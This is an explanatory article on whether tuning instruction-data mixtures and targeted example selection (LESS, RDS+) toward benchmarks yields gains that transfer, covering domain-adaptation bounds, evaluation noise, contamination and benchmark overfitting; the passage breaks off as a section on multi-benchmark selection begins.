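# Does fitting the instruction-tuning mixture to benchmarks improve performance beyond them?

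## What it means to fit a training mixture to benchmarks

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. It can then continue text fluently but often handles a plain request badly, because little of that text looks like a request followed by a good reply. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, a step called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from different and far less data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 2.3 million examples for instruction-tuning its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

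The choice of tasks affected results even in early work on instruction tuning. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them. As they added more kinds of task to the training data, scores rose on the kinds they had withheld, although adding sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. In their models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning lowered scores on withheld tasks. Most controlled experiments on mixtures since then have used models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest systems.

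### Shares of a fixed budget

Every training token costs money, so a developer has a limited budget of $B$ tokens or examples. With $T$ candidate tasks, the training mixture is a list of nonnegative weights $p_1, \dots, p_T$ that sum to 1, and task $i$ receives $p_i B$ tokens or examples.

*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes the two default mixtures. A uniform mixture gives each of the $T$ tasks the same weight, $p_i = 1/T$. A size-proportional mixture sets $p_i = |D_i|/N$, where $|D_i|$ is the number of examples available for task $i$ and $N$ is the total, so large datasets dominate. Wei and colleagues compromised by using proportional weights but giving a dataset no extra weight for examples beyond 3,000.

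Since the weights sum to 1, a new task takes its share from the others. Adding a twenty-first task to a uniform mixture cuts each of the other twenty from 5 percent to about 4.8 percent, which hardly matters. Giving a new task 30 percent of the mixture cuts the share of the others by 30 percent. *Olmo 3* reports the effect of this kind of displacement when training a model to handle long documents. When long documents made up 66 percent of the data, scores on a set of short-text benchmarks fell by 2.5 points; at 34 percent, they fell by 0.8.

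Adding a task to the mixture displaces others, and training on it can also directly raise or lower performance on them. When performance falls, researchers call it negative transfer. Because of these interactions, an optimiser may drop some tasks entirely. The method in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* gave zero weight to 103 of 309 tasks.

### The benchmarks that recur

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Eight of them turn up again and again in this literature.

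| Benchmark | Ability | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, with up to ten options |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Reasoning | Difficult puzzles and inference problems that reward step-by-step working |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | Grade-school word problems with a numerical answer |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | Questions about Wikipedia passages, with answers that are stretches of the passage |
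| DROP | Reading comprehension | Questions that require counting, comparing or adding up facts in a passage |
| HumanEval | Code | Short Python functions to complete from a description, scored by running tests |
| SWE-bench | Software engineering | Real issues from GitHub projects, to resolve by editing the project's code |
| IFEval | Instruction following | Requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs |

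### How benchmarks shape a mixture

Developers often fit a mixture to benchmarks by hand, reading the scores and adjusting the data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe doing this for an earlier Allen Institute model family in *Tülu 3*. They identified the skills on which their starting point lagged, built a separate mixture for each skill, merged these, and then added or removed datasets as new scores came in. For *Olmo 3*, the developers took a base mix of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and checked how the scores changed. Adding synthetic instruction-following data raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 and lowered HumanEval from 35.4 to 25.0. This process doesn't put benchmark questions in the training data, but the benchmarks still influence which data is chosen. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes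 the same observation about pretraining data, then makes benchmarks an explicit target for selecting it.

Targeted selection automates the search at the level of single examples. The developer supplies a query set, a small sample from the target benchmark, and an algorithm looks through a large pool for training examples that resemble it or seem likely to help with it. Princeton's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* explains one such method, LESS. Let $z$ be an example from the query set, $x$ a candidate from the pool, and $\ell$ the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. One training step of size $\eta$ on $x$ changes the loss on $z$ by roughly

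$$-\eta \,\langle \nabla \ell(z), \nabla \ell(x) \rangle .$$

If the two gradients point the same way, training on $x$ should reduce the error on $z$. LESS scores every example in the pool by a refined measure of this alignment, and in the main experiments the researchers trained on the top-scoring 5 percent. The examples selected depend heavily on how similarity is measured. For a target question in Bengali about a Bengali passage, a word-matching method selected Bengali text from unrelated tasks, while LESS selected question-answering examples in English.

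A developer can also learn the weights $p_i$ by adjusting them during training or in trial runs to improve loss or accuracy on validation data. Whether this fits the mixture to benchmarks depends on where the validation data come from. *FastMix* (2026) describes a search guided by scores on GSM8K and a second mathematics benchmark, which fits the mixture to benchmarks directly. In *ADAPT*, Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2025) instead used held-out examples of the training tasks, though they too describe the budget as moving towards "benchmark-aligned tasks".

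The most direct way to fit a training mixture to a benchmark is to include the benchmark's own training split. GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems) both have training questions separate from the test questions, and using them is allowed. This can raise scores quickly. Lambert and colleagues used only the MATH training questions in the final stage of training their 405-billion-parameter model, which was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model's MATH score rose by more than 5 points within 25 steps.

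### Degrees of held-out test

Authors commonly defend a fitted mixture by showing good results "out of domain", but their definitions vary widely. Wei and colleagues used a strict one, counting a dataset as unseen only if they had trained on no dataset of the same type. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) uses "out-of-distribution" for other datasets that pose the same task. Kadasi and colleagues call SQuAD and DROP "out-of-domain", although they drew their training data from a pool that includes 207 question-answering tasks.

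Tests of a fitted mixture can be sorted by their distance from the benchmark it was fitted to. The nearest test uses new questions from the same benchmark, and success on it shows little more than that the model has not merely memorised answers. The next uses another benchmark of the same ability. For a mixture fitted to GSM8K, this could be a different collection of mathematics problems, which is the natural way to check whether the model became better at mathematics. The farthest uses a benchmark of another ability, such as HumanEval for coding, and shows whether that ability also improved or got worse. The HumanEval score would not prove whether the gain in mathematics was real.

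A benchmark is held out from a decision about the data if it played no part in that decision, so it can be held out from one decision but not another. *Olmo 3* kept BBH and MMLU-Pro out of its base-model decisions "to prevent overfitting", then consulted BBH when mixing the instruction-tuning data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists both among 13 benchmarks whose predicted scores informed a pretraining mix. Anyone who cites BBH as independent evidence therefore has to specify which decisions it was held out from.

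Results also differ between tests at the same distance from the training data. Boglioni and colleagues tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0 percent on one dataset and 49.7 percent, no better than guessing, on another. After accounting for performance on the training task, the researchers found that some pairs of held-out scores rose and fell together in one model but moved in opposite directions in another. The study covers a single task, but it is reason enough to distrust a claim of transfer based on one held-out test.

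### Why a gain may not carry over

The crudest reason is contamination, which means that test questions, or close rewordings of them, are in the training data. This happens without any intent to cheat, because public datasets include material from each other. Lambert and colleagues searched for shared runs of eight tokens and deleted 11.3 percent of one mathematics dataset for overlap with MATH, and 3.5 percent of a coding dataset for overlap with HumanEval. This kind of matching misses paraphrases. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a more recent open training recipe, adds a search by meaning for the mathematics and science benchmarks most prone to leakage, followed by a manual check of the closest matches. Testing a model on new questions from the same benchmark is usually enough to expose a contaminated score.

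A gain can also be partly luck. Scores vary when a test is repeated, so a developer who tries many mixtures and keeps the highest scorer is partly selecting for lucky errors. Across repeated evaluations of 14 models, *Olmo 3* reports an average standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.39 on BBH. If a developer compares twenty equally good mixtures on a test as noisy as GPQA, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner will look about 2.8 points better than it is, on average. Training adds more noise. When Lambert and colleagues changed only the random seed of their 70-billion-parameter model, its average over the whole suite ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. Picking the best-scoring checkpoint from a single run can also reward luck. In the *Rufus-Air* run, training loss kept falling for three passes through the data,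 but held-out scores levelled off within the first pass and afterwards moved only within noise.

Sometimes the model has learned a real but shallow skill, which is to lay out answers in the format the benchmark expects. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The models that Lambert and colleagues trained also wrote LaTeX on a different mathematics benchmark that did not call for it, which disrupted their working and prevented a program from extracting their answers. Reading answers more leniently raised some MATH scores by up to 10 points with no change in the model. On SWE-bench, the counterpart would be learning a workflow, the particular sequence of searches, edits and test runs that suits one testing setup. New questions from the same benchmark cannot reveal this problem, because they share the format. Format can also hide real improvement, since a model that is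 better at mathematics may score badly on other benchmarks only because a script cannot read its answers.

Finally, the model may have gained a real but narrow skill, and may have become worse at other skills as a result. IFEval checks 25 types of constraint, and Lambert and colleagues generated about 30,000 training examples covering those types. When they left out this set and the companion sets for mathematics and code, their 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. They had also written a second test of the same kind with 52 new constraints, on which the model scored 17.6 with the data and 18.0 without. Both tests would ordinarily be taken to measure the same ability, so nearly all of the improvement was a benchmark-specific gain, meaning that it appeared on the target benchmark but not on a held-out benchmark of the same ability. Most other scores moved by only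 a point or two in either direction. Losses can be larger, as in the *Olmo 3* trial above, where HumanEval fell by ten points.

### How the verdict depends on the test and the baseline

The numbers in the following example are invented. A developer fits a mixture to one benchmark and compares the result with the untuned model and with two other ways of using the same budget.

| Invented scores | Target benchmark | Another benchmark, same ability | Another ability |
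|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 40 | 38 | 45 |
| Random sample of the pool | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| Uniform mixture | 46 | 42 | 46 |
| Fitted mixture | 50 | 41 | 43 |

Compared with the untuned model, the model trained on the fitted mixture scores 10 points higher on the target, 3 higher on the same-ability test and 2 lower on the test of the other ability. Depending on which result it reported, a paper could truthfully claim a large improvement, a modest one that generalises, or harm. It could also report only that the average of the three scores rose from 41.0 to 44.7, which would hide the loss. The gap between the first two gains doesn't show that 7 of the 10 points were benchmark-specific, because 3 points on a hard test may represent as much learning as 10 on an easy one.

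The result also depends on the baseline. The untuned model is a weak baseline, since almost any instruction data will teach it to answer in the expected manner. Comparing the fitted model with one trained on a random sample tests whether choosing the data carefully added anything, and here the lead shrinks to 6 points on the target and 1 on the same-ability test. The fitted mixture still leads the uniform mixture by 4 points on the target, but it trails by 1 on the same-ability test and by 3 on the other ability. The same-ability result therefore changes sign even though the fitted model is the same. The random sample differs from the uniform mixture because it reproduces the pool's proportions on average, which makes it equivalent to a size-proportional mixture.

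Real comparisons are about this fragile. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared several methods for selecting high-quality instruction data with random selection, using a 7-billion-parameter model and more than 60 experimental configurations. These methods aim at general quality rather than a named benchmark, but judging them poses the same problem. Random selection came last on MMLU alone, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, but was competitive on an average over more tasks. On one dataset, the method that looked best with 5,000 examples came out worst with 10,000.

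## What statistical theory predicts

A mixture fitted to one benchmark can score worse than expected on held-out benchmarks because its data suit the target benchmark and little else, or because the score that got it chosen was partly luck. Statisticians have studied both problems for years, mostly with models far simpler than language models. The first falls under domain-adaptation theory, which covers training on one kind of data and testing on another, and the second under the theory of adaptive data analysis, which covers repeated use of the same test.

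### The domain-adaptation bound

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on the email of its current users and then gives it to a new user, whose email is different. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly such a filter could do. They call the training distribution the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$. For any classifier $h$ that the learner could produce,

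$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda ,$$

where $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of $h$ on the source and the target. The full theorem adds a term for estimating the distance $d$ from a finite sample.

The distance counts only differences that affect the available classifiers. Any two classifiers disagree at some rate on source data and at some rate on target data, and the distance is twice the largest gap between these rates across all pairs. If the new user's emails are longer but no available classifier responds to length, the extra length doesn't add to the distance. Estimating the distance requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If that classifier mostly fails, the two distributions are close for this purpose.

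The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on source and target that a single classifier can achieve. If the new user considers newsletters spam but everyone else wants them, no filter can satisfy both, and $\lambda$ is large no matter how similar their emails are. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labelled target data, and a developer with enough of it would have little need for the source data.

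With a source error of 10 percent, a half-distance of 15 points and a $\lambda$ of 5 points, the target error is at most 30 percent. It could also be 8 percent, because the bound is an upper limit and often a loose one. Ben-David and colleagues tested an approximate version of the bound on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well over one half, the error rate expected from guessing. Even so, product types that measured as more distant from clothing did give higher error on clothing reviews.

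They also extended the bound to several sources, which brings it close to the problem of choosing a mixture. Let source $j$ supply a share $\beta_j$ of the examples and receive a weight $\alpha_j$ in training. The bound now depends on the distance between the target and the weighted mixture, which a developer can reduce by changing the weights. But moving the weights away from the sources' shares increases the sampling error, which grows with the square root of $\sum_j \alpha_j^2/\beta_j$. With two sources of equal size, equal weights make this sum 1, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make it 1.64 and raise the sampling error by 28 percent. A developer with a large pool can avoid this increase by drawing more examples from the favoured source, until that source runs out. This is a reasonable argument for fitting a mixture if only one target matters.

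### Why a third distribution gets no guarantee

Now add a held-out benchmark $U$. The bound on its error has its own distance, $d(S,U)$, and its own $\lambda$. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so

$$|d(T,U) - d(S,T)| \;\le\; d(S,U) \;\le\; d(T,U) + d(S,T).$$

As the developer moves the training data towards the target, $d(S,T)$ shrinks and $d(S,U)$ approaches $d(T,U)$, which may be smaller or larger than the initial $d(S,U)$.

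Suppose the original training data sits at 0 on a line and the target benchmark at 1. Moving the data to 1 brings it closer to a held-out benchmark at 2, from two units away to one, but the same move takes it farther from a held-out benchmark at −1, from one unit away to two. For a mixture fitted to GSM8K, another set of word problems plausibly lies beyond the target, and a test of formatting constraints such as IFEval may lie in the opposite direction, but the bound does not determine where either one lies.

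A larger distance raises the upper limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself. The model may still do better on $U$, for example because the new data are cleaner.

### Selection methods as distance minimisation

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to instruction tuning. It argues that many selection methods, though they look different, all approximately minimise a distance between the selected subset and the query set. A greedy round-robin method goes through the query examples in turn and takes the nearest remaining candidate for each. Methods based on optimal transport treat the two sets as piles of earth and look for the way to turn one into the other that moves the earth the shortest distance on average. That average is the Wasserstein distance, $W_1$.

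Write $S$ for the selected subset of $B$ examples, $Q$ for the query set and $T$ for the test set. Leaving out the sampling error, their first bound on the test loss is

$$L_T \;\le\; W_1(S,Q) + W_1(Q,T) + L_S + \tilde\lambda .$$

$L_S$ is the loss on the training subset, and $\tilde\lambda$ has the same role as $\lambda$ above and is small only if the pool contains some subset of the right size that produces a model that does well on that subset, the query set and the test set at once. Choosing examples close to the query set reduces $W_1(S,Q)$, but Nayak and colleagues state that this alone guarantees nothing. The chosen examples may be noisy or contradict each other, which raises $L_S$, or the pool may lack the necessary skills, which raises $\tilde\lambda$.

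Once the query set is fixed, no selection rule can change its distance from the test set, $W_1(Q,T)$. This distance should be small when both sets come from the same benchmark, but it may be large when the test set comes from a held-out benchmark.

The bound rests on strong assumptions. The loss must be symmetric, convex and bounded, and must depend on the difference between a prediction and the right answer. The usual loss for language models is unbounded and doesn't have this form. The query set must also exceed a size that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. In the 8,192 dimensions that Nayak and colleagues use for one of their plots, 95 percent confidence would require a query set whose size is a constant times a number with more than 13,000 digits, while real query sets are small samples. The bound is therefore more useful as a list of ways targeted selection can fail,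 and it would be wrong to treat it as a forecast of scores.

Their second bound limits how much the subset closest to the query set can gain over a random sample of the same size. It assumes some smoothness and a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't have. The leading term that depends on the budget $B$ shrinks as $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension, so the possible advantage of selection falls as the budget grows. This makes sense, because a developer who trains on the whole pool has nothing left to select. But the term shrinks very slowly when $d$ is large. In 8,192 dimensions, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces it by less than 0.04 percent. The bound also contains the distance between the pool and the query set, which doesn't shrink with the budget. So if selection loses its advantage quickly in practice, this bound doesn't explain why.

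### Selection on noise

Even a mixture with no real advantage can win a comparison by luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of that population correctly, its score on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/500}$, or about 2.2 percentage points.

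Suppose a developer trains one model on each possible combination of seven datasets, 127 in all, and tests every model on a 500-question benchmark. Suppose also that all 127 models have a true accuracy of 50 percent. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will on average be 2.59 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 55.8 percent. On 500 new questions, the top-scoring model's expected score is 50 percent again.

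In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the models answer the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, every score rises, which favours no mixture over another. Models also tend to fail on the same questions. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images on average, against the 62 percent expected if their errors were independent. If the errors in two scores have correlation $\rho$, the winner's expected inflation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors.

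*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of language models. The difference between two models' scores on the same questions usually has about the same variance as a single score. Independent errors would give twice that variance, so the rule implies a correlation of about one half, and the 5.8 points shrink to about 4.1. Much of the remaining noise comes from models giving different answers when asked the same question again, and averaging several answers per question reduces it. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, Wang estimates that comparing models question by question and averaging their answers can lower the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

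Mixtures differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score usually brings some real improvement, though part of its lead is due to chance. If true accuracy varied across mixtures as much as the noise did, and the errors were independent, about half of the top-scoring mixture's lead over the average mixture would be real.

### When each choice depends on earlier scores

The developer with seven datasets fixed the list of mixtures in advance. More often, people look at the latest scores before deciding what to try next, and the usual guarantees then no longer hold. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) compare the two situations in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. For $m$ questions chosen in advance, the sample needed for accurate answers grows only with $\log m$. If each question may depend on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages from the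 same data, the sample needed can grow in proportion to $m$.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that it takes little skill to raise a leaderboard score through repeated submissions. A contestant submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the apparent gain grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, although the contestant has learned nothing about any other question. In a simulation with a leaderboard based on 4,000 labels, the final submission did no better than chance on 8,000 other labels.

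Dwork and colleagues borrow their remedy, differential privacy, from privacy research. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one example barely affects the probability of any result. They prove that analysts can't easily overfit to particular examples if they see the data only through such an algorithm, for instance as scores with a little random noise added. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than the square root.

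Ordinary users may apply the Ladder informally. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running it. They also examined a Kaggle contest with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting. A person adjusting a mixture over a few rounds is probably closer to those contestants than to the attacker. This argument applies less to an automated search that follows small changes in a benchmark score.

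### What happened when researchers rebuilt the tests

By 2019, researchers had spent nearly a decade tuning models against the same images in ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but the models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Later models therefore lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost more if developers had mostly been fitting noise.

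Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to noise in how the replication selected its images. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the old images by using the share of annotators who accepted each image's label. With only about ten annotators per image, some poor candidates passed by luck. Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, which left only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

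This is good evidence against the worst fears about reusing a test, but it applies only partly to training mixtures. Recht and colleagues suggest that overfitting may have stayed low because developers were choosing among similar models, all trained on a fixed training set, whereas fitting a mixture changes the training set itself. The new images, like any new questions written for the same benchmark, also could not reveal a skill too narrow to carry over to other benchmarks.

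Language benchmarks have given a less uniform result. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the originals, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the original questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. Memorising test questions is contamination, which is a different problem from choosing the luckiest of many uncontaminated scores. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

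Zhang and colleagues also tested lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems. They called this evidence of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In benchmarking, the law covers both lucky scores and training data that suit one test too narrowly. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2, a small, old model, was overfitted to parts of a public test suite. The model earned strong leaderboard scores but did not generalise meaningfully.

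### The size and sign of transfer

The theory doesn't determine how much training on one real task helps or hurts another, and upper limits on error can't even show which of the two will happen. Two tasks may use very different text and still draw on the same skill, as code and logic puzzles might. Two others may look almost identical but require different kinds of answers, such as a single number in one and a full explanation in the other, so that training on either makes the model worse at the other. Distances between texts may fail to predict the effect in both cases, and in the experiments by Nayak and colleagues only distances based on gradients consistently predicted performance. Researchers have to train and test a model to find out whether more code in the mixture raises its reading-comprehension score.

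## Experiments that pick training examples for a target benchmark

Most experiments on targeted selection test the trained model only on new questions from the benchmark that guided the selection, so they don't show whether any gain carried over to other benchmarks. A few of the studies below tested more widely, though usually as a side question. Nearly all of them used models of 3 to 13 billion parameters.

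### How LESS scores a training example

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) turned the gradient comparison described earlier into a practical method. They selected examples from a pool of about 270,000 to target three benchmarks: MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, a reading-comprehension test in nine languages.

Xia and colleagues first warm up the model by training it on a random 5 percent of the pool for four passes, saving a copy after each pass. They use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The warm-up matters because a model that has seen no instruction data gives misleading gradients. When they skipped it, the average score over the three benchmarks was 46.2, compared with 49.3 for the full method and 46.0 for random selection.

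Next, they compute a gradient for every example in the pool at each saved copy. Even with LoRA, a gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model has around 100 million entries. Multiplying it by a random matrix compresses it to 8,192 entries and roughly preserves its similarity to other gradients. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on a single GPU, but a developer can reuse the stored results for any later target.

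They then score each pool example $x$ against each query example $z$, with two corrections to the simple formula. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step using a running record of past gradients. The score therefore uses the step that Adam would take, $\Gamma(x)$, in place of the raw gradient of $x$. Short responses also produce larger gradients than long ones and would otherwise fill the selection, so the score uses only the angle between the two vectors and ignores their length:

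$$\text{Influence}(x,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \, \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z;\theta_i),\, \Gamma(x;\theta_i)\big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model after pass $i$ of the warm-up, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during that pass. In Princeton's plain-language account, the researchers treat using angles as a workaround, because selecting individual tokens would address the problem more directly but take too much computation.

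For a benchmark with several subtasks, LESS averages the query gradients within each subtask and scores each pool example by its best match among these averages. It then trains the final model on the top-scoring 5 percent of the pool, about 13,500 examples.

Xia and colleagues tested three base models on the three benchmarks. In all nine combinations, training on the data LESS selected beat training on a random 5 percent of the pool, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. In five, it also beat training on the entire pool, which suggests that some of the pool was useless or harmful for those targets. Data that Llama 2 7B selected also helped a 13-billion-parameter model and a model from another family.

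Each of these scores comes from the benchmark that guided the selection. The query examples also appeared in the test prompts as worked examples, so the method may have favoured data that suited the prompt format as well as the skill. Xia and colleagues list two other weaknesses. Lower loss doesn't always bring higher accuracy, especially when answers are long. LESS also scores each example separately, so two copies of the same example get the same score, although the second probably adds little.

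### Comparing hidden states instead of gradients

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, asked whether selection methods still work on pools as large as those that developers use. The method that did best, RDS+, needs no gradients. It runs each example through the model and collects the last layer's hidden states, which are the vectors the model computes for each token. For an example of $L$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_L$, it takes the weighted average

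$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j}.$$

Later tokens get more weight because each token's hidden state reflects only the text up to that token. The similarity between two examples is the cosine of the angle between their weighted averages. Ivison and colleagues then select training examples by the round-robin method described earlier, which prevents a few query examples from determining the whole selection.

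The researchers fine-tuned a separate Llama 2 7B model for each of seven benchmarks, choosing 10,000 training examples each time. One benchmark was AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests on which a judge model compares answers. With a pool of 200,000 examples, RDS+ averaged 46.4, LESS 44.2, and a random sample balanced across data sources 42.2. With the full pool of 5.8 million, RDS+ rose to 50.5 and the balanced random sample scored 41.1. LESS required too much compute to run on the larger pool. Four of the seven selection methods did worse when choosing from more data.

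RDS+'s average lead over LESS is not as secure as it looks. Almost four-fifths of it came from HumanEval, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6 on only 148 test problems. LESS did better on GSM8K and TyDiQA. Each selection method's scores also came from single training runs.

The result also seems to conflict with the earlier one. Xia and colleagues' hidden-state method, which used only the last token, did worse than random selection on all three of their benchmarks. But when Ivison and colleagues reduced RDS+ to the last token, its average score fell by only one point. The weighted average over tokens therefore explains little of the disagreement, and the selection rule and the different data pool probably explain more.

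Ivison and colleagues also used RDS+ to select a single training set of 326,000 examples for all seven benchmarks. It averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the hand-curated Tülu 2 mixture and 47.5 for a balanced random sample. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B and the data behind Tülu 3, RDS+ scored 76.1, the balanced random sample 74.7 and the official Tülu 3 mixture 73.3. These comparisons favour RDS+ because it had query examples from every test, whereas the curators were aiming at a wider range of skills. Scoring the pool also takes computation that a developer could spend on training. Once the researchers counted that computation, RDS+ was worthwhile only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more.

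### Distance, loss and accuracy

LESS and RDS+ each combine a measure of similarity with a rule for choosing examples, and earlier comparisons often changed both together. Nayak and colleagues varied them separately. They trained Llama 2 7B on subsets of a pool of about 198,000 examples, with BBH, HumanEval, GSM8K, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro as targets. The query sets ranged from 8 examples for GSM8K to 81 for BBH.

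One experiment tested whether closeness to the query set matters by ranking the pool by distance, dividing it into ten bands, and training a separate model on 500 examples from each band. With the gradient features from LESS, loss on the query set rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. With RDS+ or an off-the-shelf text-embedding model, the relationship was weak or inconsistent. On BBH, the band RDS+ ranked farthest produced the lowest loss.

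Accuracy was harder to predict. With gradient features, it tended to fall as distance increased on four of the five targets. Yet in the nearest band, data selected with the embedding model led to higher accuracy than data selected with LESS on four of the five, despite a much higher loss. The loss favors LESS because Nayak and colleagues computed it on the query set, the examples that LESS selects data to fit. The loss also covers every token of a reference answer, whereas GSM8K scores only the final number.

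When the nearest band was split into ten narrower ones, gradient distance still tracked loss, but accuracy was similar across all ten. Many different subsets seem to work about equally well if they are reasonably close to the target.

They then increased the budget from 500 to 10,000 examples, training three models with different random seeds at each size. LESS with round-robin selection had the lowest loss on every target. It also had the highest accuracy on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ did best on GSM8K. Random selection usually trailed at small budgets but became more competitive as budgets grew. It performed well against the targeted methods on HumanEval, and often matched or beat several of them on TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro.

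The selection rule mattered too. The original LESS rule, which takes the highest scores overall, did worse than the alternatives on three of the five targets, perhaps because the training examples it picked were relevant to only some of the query examples. Round-robin selection worked best at small budgets, and methods based on optimal transport worked better at large ones.

These results are less favorable to RDS+ than those of Ivison and colleagues, partly because the benchmarks differ. Nayak and colleagues left out AlpacaEval because its judge model was too expensive. In the earlier experiment with 200,000 examples, AlpacaEval alone accounted for about 60 percent of RDS+'s lead over an ordinary random sample.

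Nayak and colleagues repeated their experiments on four newer models: Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. Gradient distance again tracked loss, and LESS with round-robin was the best of the similarity measures on most targets. But for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, whose developers pretrained them on a lot of text for their size, gradient distance predicted accuracy on BBH and HumanEval less well.

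On MMLU-Pro, the untuned Qwen3 model beat the tuned versions. The researchers suggest that the model had nothing useful left to learn from the pool, or that test material had leaked into its pretraining data. A comparison with random selection alone would have missed this result, because one selection method can look better than another even when both make the model worse.

Some later work still judges selection by loss. In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) select examples using less compute than it takes to calculate a gradient for every one. To a first approximation, if one training step on $x$ lowers the loss on $z$, then a step on $z$ lowers the loss on $x$ by the same amount. They therefore train briefly on the query set and select the pool examples whose predictions change most. In most of their experiments, including instruction tuning with Llama 3 8B,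 this produced lower loss than rival methods on new examples from the target dataset. But Nayak and colleagues found that loss and accuracy were only loosely connected, so this result doesn't establish a gain in accuracy even on the target, let alone on another benchmark.

### Selecting for seven benchmarks at once

Developers usually want one model to do well on several benchmarks. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used LESS to choose a single training set for seven benchmarks. They used Llama 3 8B and a pool of reasoning data, and gave each benchmark the same number of query examples.

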